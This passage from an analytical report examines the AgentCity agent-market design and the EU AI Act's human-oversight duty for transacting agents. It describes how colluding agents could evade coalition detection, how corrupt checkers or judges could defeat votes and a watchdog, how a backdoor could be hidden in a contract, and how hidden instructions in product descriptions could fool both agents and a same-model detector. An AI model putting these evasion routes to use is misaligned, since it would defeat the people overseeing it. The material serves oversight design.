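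- Nora: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.552
- Oscar: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.470

Nora's agent wins even though it costs $200 more. Oscar's would have had to ask for less than $295 to win. This makes sense if reputation reflects the quality of the work, but newcomers will have to charge less until they have a record.

AgentCity checks each of the three tasks differently. For the fetched pages, software compares a code computed from the result with the expected code. Three programs sort the pages separately, and at least two must agree. A person approves the final report. Another program, the Guardian, compares each agent's output with its last 20 tasks and freezes the agent if the output is very unusual. This can catch a sudden change, but an agent that has misled people from the start will look normal.

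The two-out-of-three check depends on the checkers being independent. Ruan and Zhang assume that an honest checker has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation. At least one of three honest checkers would then notice it 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, and at least one of two would notice it 75% of the time. If two of the three are cheating, the chance of catching it is zero, because they outvote the third. In the paper's example, one bidder supplies two of the three programs that sort the pages, and a clerk approves this. Checkers that run on the same AI model may also make the same mistakes, and in the worst case three of them are no better than one.

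When the work passes, Nora's agent is due $700 minus 3% in fees, or $679. The system then adjusts the payment by up to 25% for reputation. A reputation score of 0.8 adds 15%, so she receives $780.85. The extra $101.85 comes from a common treasury.

The paper's text bases the payment on the bid, but its sample code uses the task's budget. Unless the system first lowers the budget to the winning price, an agent could bid almost nothing, win the task and collect the full budget. The DAO's investors faced the same mismatch between an English explanation and the code.

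The sample code also makes it easy to escape a bad reputation. An agent that has not been banned and has no work in progress can leave, get its deposit back and register again with a score of 0.5, so any agent with a lower score would gain by doing this. Xiong and colleagues found much the same weakness in the public agent registries.

### Stakes and the treasury

Each agent also deposits a stake before starting a task and loses some of it if the system finds a violation. The prototype's stakes are tiny. Ruan and Zhang calculate that the stake for a low-risk task would deter only cheating worth less than about 10 cents.

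Realistic stakes would be very large. The researchers assume that the system detects cheating 80.5% of the time and then takes 33% of the stake. If a single task gives an agent the chance to steal the whole value of a $100,000 project, the deterrence condition from the collusion experiment requires a stake of

$100,000 ÷ (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ $376,000.

An honest agent gets this money back, but few owners could afford to lock it up. The researchers acknowledge that rich firms might end up doing most of the work, and they suggest letting small owners pool their stakes. But pool members share any fine in proportion to their contributions, so an owner who put in a tenth of the pool would pay only a tenth of the fine if their own agent cheated.

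The treasury also has a projected deficit. For an economy with 100 projects a month, each worth $10,000, the researchers estimate income of about $51,000 and spending of about $98,700, of which $97,000 goes to bonuses for agents with good reputations. Halving the bonus rate would roughly balance the budget.

Even then, about 60% of the income would come from forfeited stakes. If agents behaved better, as the design intends, this income would shrink while the bonuses grew. A higher fee on every project would be safer, since it does not depend on misconduct.

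### Does holding each owner responsible align the whole?

AgentCity records an owner for every agent and for any agents or tools that agent creates, and penalties fall on that owner. Ruan and Zhang argue that owners will therefore make sure their agents behave. They expect that if most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will act as people want, "without top-down rules".

The argument works best when the victim is another participant. If Oscar's agent delivers false data to Nora's, she can complain and he loses money, which gives him a reason to fix or replace the agent. The argument works less well when the harm falls on outsiders. Laura and Mark, the furniture makers in the collusion example, would be happy with agents that divided the market between them, while the people paying more for chairs and tables would have no vote or stake.

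AgentCity's founders could ban collusion in the foundational contracts, and the human panel could punish it. But the protection would then come from a top-down rule, not from each agent's loyalty to its owner.

Harm can also arise without any agent breaking a rule. In Kohli's simulated stock market, agents with sensible risk limits made price falls worse by selling at the same time. A perfect record of ownership would identify every seller but would not show which of them had done anything wrong. The remedies that worked in the simulation require someone to set rules for the whole market.

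Even when the culprit is clear, the penalty may not work. An owner may be unable to predict what an agent will do, or may be willing to lose the stake for a larger gain elsewhere. The owner may also be hard to find. The researchers describe the person who pays the penalty as having legal standing, but the sample registration code checks only that the owner's blockchain address isn't blank.

Several rules also count agents when they should count owners. Fifty agents with one owner get 50 votes. A concentration limit stops any agent from winning more than roughly 63% of the tasks when many agents compete. But three agents with the same owner could each win a third of the tasks without exceeding the limit. If the ownership records were reliable, AgentCity could apply both rules to owners instead.

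### What the design does not guarantee

Ruan and Zhang are open about many of the gaps. They do not guarantee that AgentCity will:

- detect software that gives correct results by faulty means
- spot a hidden malicious function before the software runs
- find small coalitions, or ones that coordinate only on important votes
- withstand tampering by the company that supplies the AI models
- have competent and honest human judges

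The system looks for coalitions by comparing how agents rank the plans, and flags agents whose rankings are too similar. Colluding agents could avoid detection by agreeing on a first choice and shuffling the rest. Honest agents that run on the same model might rank the plans alike and be flagged by mistake.

The clerks are another weak point because the main analysis assumes they are trustworthy. If the Codifier and the program it uses to produce code were both corrupt, they could hide a backdoor in a contract. The researchers estimate that the backdoor would pass every automatic check and that a human reviewer would miss it 50% to 70% of the time. They consider that risk unacceptable for critical infrastructure. The standard qualification for a judge is a computer science degree and ten hours of training, so the researchers recommend using a professional auditor for high-risk projects.

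One fault that the automatic checks would miss is the one in The DAO, which paid out before updating its records. The researchers say that a reviewer found this fault in an earlier version of their registration contract, and that they corrected it and found no others. Yet their sample code for returning an agent's stake still pays the agent before deleting the record of the stake, so an agent might be able to collect repeatedly, as Clara did. Swapping two lines would fix this, and nobody has lost money because the code is only a sample. But the error shows that experts can check a published rule for a well-known fault and still miss it.

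Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, worries that systems of fixed rules may give technical experts more power once the rules become even slightly complex. He also suspects that using AI in governance mostly shifts people's effort to managing the bots. AgentCity's own figures give this suspicion some support. The treasury projection budgets for only ten human reviews a month, at $12.50 each, in an economy that would complete about 800 tasks. The Guardian's threshold would flag around 2.28% of normal work, or 18 tasks a month, and a person must clear every freeze. The true number should be lower because two scoring methods have to agree, but how much lower depends on whether they make the same errors.

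### Bribing the human panel

The Override Panel, a group of human judges, has final authority. Its recommended size is seven members. It can freeze or release agents, order penalties and change the constitution. AgentCity would therefore already have a way to override its automatic rules, which Ethereum's users had to improvise. Judges may not rule on projects in which their own agents take part.

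Each judge deposits a stake, which the others can take away by a two-thirds vote. For a panel of *q* judges and a project worth *V*, Ruan and Zhang recommend a stake of *V* ÷ *q* and estimate the minimum cost of bribing the panel as

*two-thirds of q, rounded up × stake per judge*.

With seven judges and a $100,000 project, the bribes would total 5 × $14,286, or about $71,400. The researchers conclude that bribery would be irrational for anyone who stood to gain less than that. But their calculation of agents' stakes allows for an attacker who can take the full $100,000, who would still make about $28,600 after paying the bribes. If the same judges supervised 20 such projects at once, their stakes would have to cover all 20.

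More basically, the formula sets the price of a bribe at the stake a judge would lose, but corrupt judges may not lose it. According to the main text, removing a judge takes five votes out of seven, so three bribed judges could block any removal. A judge who is safe from removal might accept far less than $14,286. An attacker might need only one judge for some decisions, because the sample code lets a single authorised judge approve work, release a frozen agent or pay money out of the treasury. Judges must take turns only after two decisions of the same kind in a row.

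The appendix describes a safeguard for when most judges are corrupt. A program called the watchdog would flag any judge who approved more than 95% of cases, approved more than 20 in a row, or weakened more than three rules in 30 days. Two flags against the same judge would freeze the whole system, and only the unflagged judges, acting unanimously, could lift the freeze.

This protects against careless corruption, because a single honest judge could keep the system frozen. But the watchdog counts decisions without assessing them. Five corrupt judges who rejected every tenth request would have a 90% approval rate and never approve more than nine in a row, so they could approve a fraudulent request without being flagged.

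Honest judges might be easier to flag than corrupt ones. In a market where most work is good, honest judges should approve most of it, and the researchers estimate that a judge who approves 95% of cases has a 24.4% chance of being flagged each month. If the two honest judges were flagged and the five corrupt ones were not, the corrupt judges could lift a freeze by themselves.

The watchdog also cannot replace the panel. If nobody resolves a freeze within 72 hours, no new projects can start, and those already running stop after their current step. An honest judge could therefore keep the market closed but not restore an honest panel. The researchers accept that if the panel and most of the agents are corrupt, the design has no defence left. An outside body that could appoint new judges would help, although people would then have to trust that body.

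### Ostrom's shared resources and an experiment without results

Ruan and Zhang take much of their inspiration from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. They cite laboratory experiments in which groups that could not communicate achieved 37% of the possible benefit from a shared resource, while groups that could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties achieved 97% to 100%. Ostrom and others also found that people complied better with rules they had made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them.

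Some evidence suggests that AI agents differ from people here. The researchers describe a 2025 replication in which language-model agents achieved 100% with both agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk.

AgentCity is supposed to satisfy all eight of the principles that Ostrom drew from successful communities, but it fits at least two poorly. One is that the people affected by the rules can help change them, but AgentCity's agents can change only the plans for their own jobs. Another is that outside authorities respect the community's right to govern itself. The researchers say nobody outside can override the agents' contracts, yet human judges whom the agents did not choose can freeze or cancel the work. That power may well be necessary, but it makes AgentCity less like Ostrom's communities. Another difference is that an agent can leave and register again, while fishers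 who depend on a lake have to live with its condition for years.

No results yet show whether the design works. The paper says the experiments are in progress, and no findings seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The only tests it reports are small pilots with five agents and mock contracts, which checked that the experiment could run. One passage begins "Our results suggest", but the paper correctly says in its list of limitations that every claim is still a hypothesis.

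The main experiment would have 200 agents share a pool of resources and complete ten projects over 200 rounds. The researchers would run it ten times under each of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the agents have |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No rules or contracts |
| Emergent | Discussion and written instructions, but no contracts to enforce them |
| Structural | Rules they vote on and contracts that enforce them, but no financial incentives |
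| Full | The same, plus stakes, payments and simulated human judges |

The researchers predict that agents will complete more than 80% of the projects under the full design and less than 40% with no rules. Halfway through the first experiment, the researchers will remove 20 agents with good reputations, add 15 hostile ones and declare one finished project a failure. A second experiment will compare only the baseline and the full design, with 50 to 1,000 agents.

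Even good results would leave some of the hardest questions open. The simulated judges follow fixed decision rules, so they cannot take bribes, get tired or be incompetent. Five of the hostile agents will vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of coalition to detect. In the smallest market, hostile agents will make up about 35% of all agents after the disruption, just above the one-third that the researchers say the design can tolerate.

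The experiment also cannot test Ostrom's finding about self-made rules. The researchers plan to measure an "Endogenous Compliance Premium", the extra compliance that comes from agents making their own rules, by comparing the structural arrangement with the emergent one. But those two differ in whether software enforces the rules, so better compliance might come from the enforcement instead. Separating the two effects would require a fifth group of agents that work under the same contracts without having voted on them.

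## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight, applied to agents that deal with each other

AgentCity's designers chose to put people in charge of their agents. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk (Article 14). Human oversight is people's ability to understand, stop and correct what an automated system does.

### What Article 14 requires

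Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to prevent harms such as overpaying for something. The provider can build oversight tools into the system, tell the firm that uses it which measures to take, or do both. Riskier and more autonomous systems need more oversight.

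As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The article rarely requires a person to approve a result before anyone acts on it. It does so for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match first.

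The deployer, the firm that uses the system, has lighter duties than the provider. It must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act does not oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers design. This is debatable, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and a court might decide that these include the instructions on oversight. If the paper's reading is right, a bank could buy an agent with excellent oversight controls and hardly use those controls.

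### A start date in December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

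Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Providers therefore have no official standard to follow for human oversight.

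The original Act also exempted most high-risk systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026, until their design changed significantly. Agents might not keep such an exemption for long, since developers often replace the models that agents run on.

### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. An agent's classification depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of uses in Annex III as exhaustive and give examples on both sides of the line. Applied to agents that transact, they lead to these results:

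| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores a person who wants a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Scores the person and sets the interest rate in one process | Yes |
| Only sets the rate, using a score from a separate system | No |
| Scores a person for a holiday loan | No |
| Scores a company from its accounts | No |
| Prices life or health insurance for a person | Yes |
| Prices car insurance | No |
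| Buys tiles, books hotels or sells used snowboards | No |

A lender's agent that examined Frank's household finances before lending him money would be high-risk, but the purchasing agent that overpaid for his tiles would not. Nor would the agents that traded in Project Deal or the ones that divided a market between two firms. Investment firms' trading algorithms are not listed as high-risk either, although separate EU rules require the firms to monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

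A smart contract that only checks fixed conditions is probably not an AI system under the Act, because the Act covers software that infers how to produce its output. Article 14 could therefore apply to a lending agent but not to the automatic rules of the market where it lends.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a credit scorer out of the high-risk class just by adding a human approval step. Splitting it into several agents doesn't work either, because the guidelines require linked agents to be assessed together. An agent advertised for every kind of task counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and marketing, and one line in the terms of service is not enough. This could make many general-purpose assistants high-risk, including some whose makers never considered credit scoring.

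The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, summarised in DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers asked for stronger testing and oversight of AI that is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. These broader criteria could cover a purchasing agent with a large budget, which could be highly autonomous and make irreversible payments, even though Annex III does not mention purchasing.

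### One loan and two overseers

People can oversee an agent by approving each action beforehand (a human "in the loop"), by watching it work and intervening when necessary (a human "on the loop"), or by reviewing its actions afterwards. All three are harder when the agent deals with another firm's agent.

Suppose Paula wants to borrow €8,000 to repair her roof. A loan broker's agent sends her details to a bank's agent, which decides whether to lend. Quentin oversees the broker's agent and Rosa oversees the bank's. Paula takes home €2,400 a month after tax, and the broker's agent reports this as her monthly income. The bank's agent mistakes the figure for her pay before tax, calculates that she takes home only €1,800, and refuses the loan.

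Only the bank's agent clearly falls under Article 14. It is high-risk because it judges whether Paula is creditworthy. The broker's agent may not be high-risk, since the draft guidelines exclude systems that only help people apply for credit. Rosa must therefore have proper oversight tools, but Quentin may have none.

If Quentin had to approve the application before it went out, he would see a correct income and approve it. If Rosa had to approve the refusal, she would see a sensible decision about someone who takes home €1,800. Both could do their jobs carefully and still miss the mistake, because finding it requires comparing their two screens.

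Watching the agents would not help with a single loan application, because a mistaken refusal looks like any other. But if the same mistake affected hundreds of applicants, Rosa might notice that the bank was turning down far more of this broker's clients than before. She could then stop her agent from dealing with the broker, though she would have to ask Quentin to find out what was wrong.

Comparing the two firms' logs in a later review would reveal the mistake, but each firm has only its own log, and both have reasons not to share them, such as their customers' privacy. By the time of the review, Paula may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. The bank could correct her score but not cancel the other loan, and she would have to seek compensation under other laws.

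Paula is the person most likely to spot the mistake, because she knows what she earns. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. If the bank told her it had assumed take-home pay of €1,800, she could correct it at once. An automatic rule could also have prevented the mistake by rejecting any income figure not labelled as before or after tax.

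Nobody has a clear duty to oversee the whole deal. The draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their provider set them up to serve a high-risk purpose together, but this probably does not cover two firms' agents that happen to meet in a market.

### When a stop button comes too late

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the controls in Article 14 suit AI agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger specified in advance, but agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible payment. People may also be unable to follow what agents are doing, particularly when several interact at high speed. The companies that build agents often lack detailed information about the underlying model, because the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough.

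Knight Capital's accident showed how much money a program can lose before anyone stops it, but stopping an agent promptly can also do harm. Suppose an agent has agreed to sell 100 tonnes of copper and is about to buy the copper from another firm. If its overseer presses the stop button between the two deals, her company will owe copper it does not have, which is hardly the "safe state" that Article 14 calls for.

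One reply is that people can set limits before an agent acts. Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks according to their risk, along with a legal list of acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. A firm might let its agent buy stationery freely, require a person's approval for a new supplier, and forbid it to take out a loan. Under the Act's recitals, providers should also, where appropriate, build in constraints that the AI system cannot override.

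Limits avoid part of the problem with kill switches, because nobody has to predict why something will go wrong. A spending cap works whether the agent is confused or a criminal has taken it over, just as a trading halt works whatever caused the crash. A limit can also give an overseer time to act. If irreversible payments had to wait an hour, the overseer would have a realistic chance of stopping a bad one.

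But a limit would not have helped Paula, since refusing a loan costs the bank nothing and would probably pass as a safe action. Limits work best against large losses and much less well against small mistakes that an agent repeats thousands of times. They also would not satisfy Article 14 on their own, because people must still be able to oversee the system while it runs.

### How much one day's review would take

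Suppose a firm oversees a group of agents that make 200,000 transactions a day, of which 0.1%, or 200, are harmful. Spending three minutes reviewing each transaction would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 people working eight hours each. The firm therefore uses a detector that catches 90% of the harmful transactions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
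| Flagged | 180 | 1,998 | 2,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 197,802 | 197,822 |
| Total | 200 | 199,800 | 200,000 |

Reviewing 2,178 flags at three minutes each takes about 109 hours, enough work for 14 people. Only one flag in 12 marks a harmful transaction, and another 20 harmful transactions go through without review.

Most of the review time goes to false alarms. Catching 95% of the harmful transactions instead of 90% would find ten more and add only half an hour of review. Wrongly flagging 0.5% of the harmless ones instead of 1% would cut the review to about 59 hours. Better-behaved agents would barely shorten the review. With one-tenth as many harmful transactions, it would still take about 101 hours, and only one flag in 112 would be correct.

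Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, the firm pays about $3,270 a day, or $18 for each harmful transaction the detector catches. That is cheap for catching a wrongly refused mortgage, but far more than the money at risk in a five-cent x402 payment.

### AI overseers first, people for hard cases

In the layered design proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, AI overseers pass hard cases up to human experts, which could reduce this workload. Suppose an AI overseer reads the 2,178 flags first and dismisses 90% of the false alarms, but also 5% of the real ones. People could review the remaining 371 cases in less than 19 hours, but missed harms would rise from 20 to 29.

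Nearly half of the remaining cases are real, which should also help the reviewers concentrate. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who see eleven false alarms for every real one could easily start dismissing them all.

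The layered design has two weaknesses, and the first is that reviewers may defer to the AI overseer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would defer to AI suggestions. The radiologists rated 50 breast scans after seeing a suggested rating they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

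Checking a loan is different from reading a scan, so these figures may not carry over exactly. But someone with three minutes per case and less training than a radiologist seems unlikely to be better at resisting bad advice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and similarly found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also warned that such policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

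Article 14 requires little to counter automation bias. Overseers should remain aware of their tendency towards it, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. A firm could go further by making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI overseer's. This would take longer, but it would give reviewers an independent judgement to compare with the AI's.

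The other weakness is that an AI overseer may make the same mistakes as the agents it watches. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Both studies tested older models on questions rather than transactions, so the size of the problem in a market is unknown.

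A weakness shared by the agents and the detector could be hard to notice. Suppose the detector runs on the same model as the agents, and 60 of the day's 200 harmful transactions come from hidden instructions in sellers' product descriptions. If the instructions work on both, the detector misses all 60 and catches 90% of the other 140, or 126. It now misses 74 harmful transactions instead of 20, but the number of flags falls only from 2,178 to 2,124, so the reviewers' workload barely changes.

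Using another company's model might help, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Ordinary code is a better safeguard where it can do the job, for example by comparing a price with an outside source. AP2 requires ordinary code for the main payment checks for a similar reason. But ordinary code cannot judge whether a product description is misleading, so some checks will still need a language model or a person.

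Random checks would find the missed cases slowly. With 74 of them among nearly 198,000 unflagged transactions, reviewers would have to read about 2,700, on average, to find one. Planting test cases is quicker. Airport security software adds fake images of weapons to real luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A firm could add 100 harmful transactions to a test copy of the day's records and count how many its AI overseer catches. In the example, it would catch about 63 instead of 90, provided the planted cases included hidden instructions.

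The firm could also attach wrong recommendations to some of these cases to measure how often its reviewers overrule the AI overseer. Article 14 does not expressly require either test, but the standards bodies could add both to the standards they are still writing.
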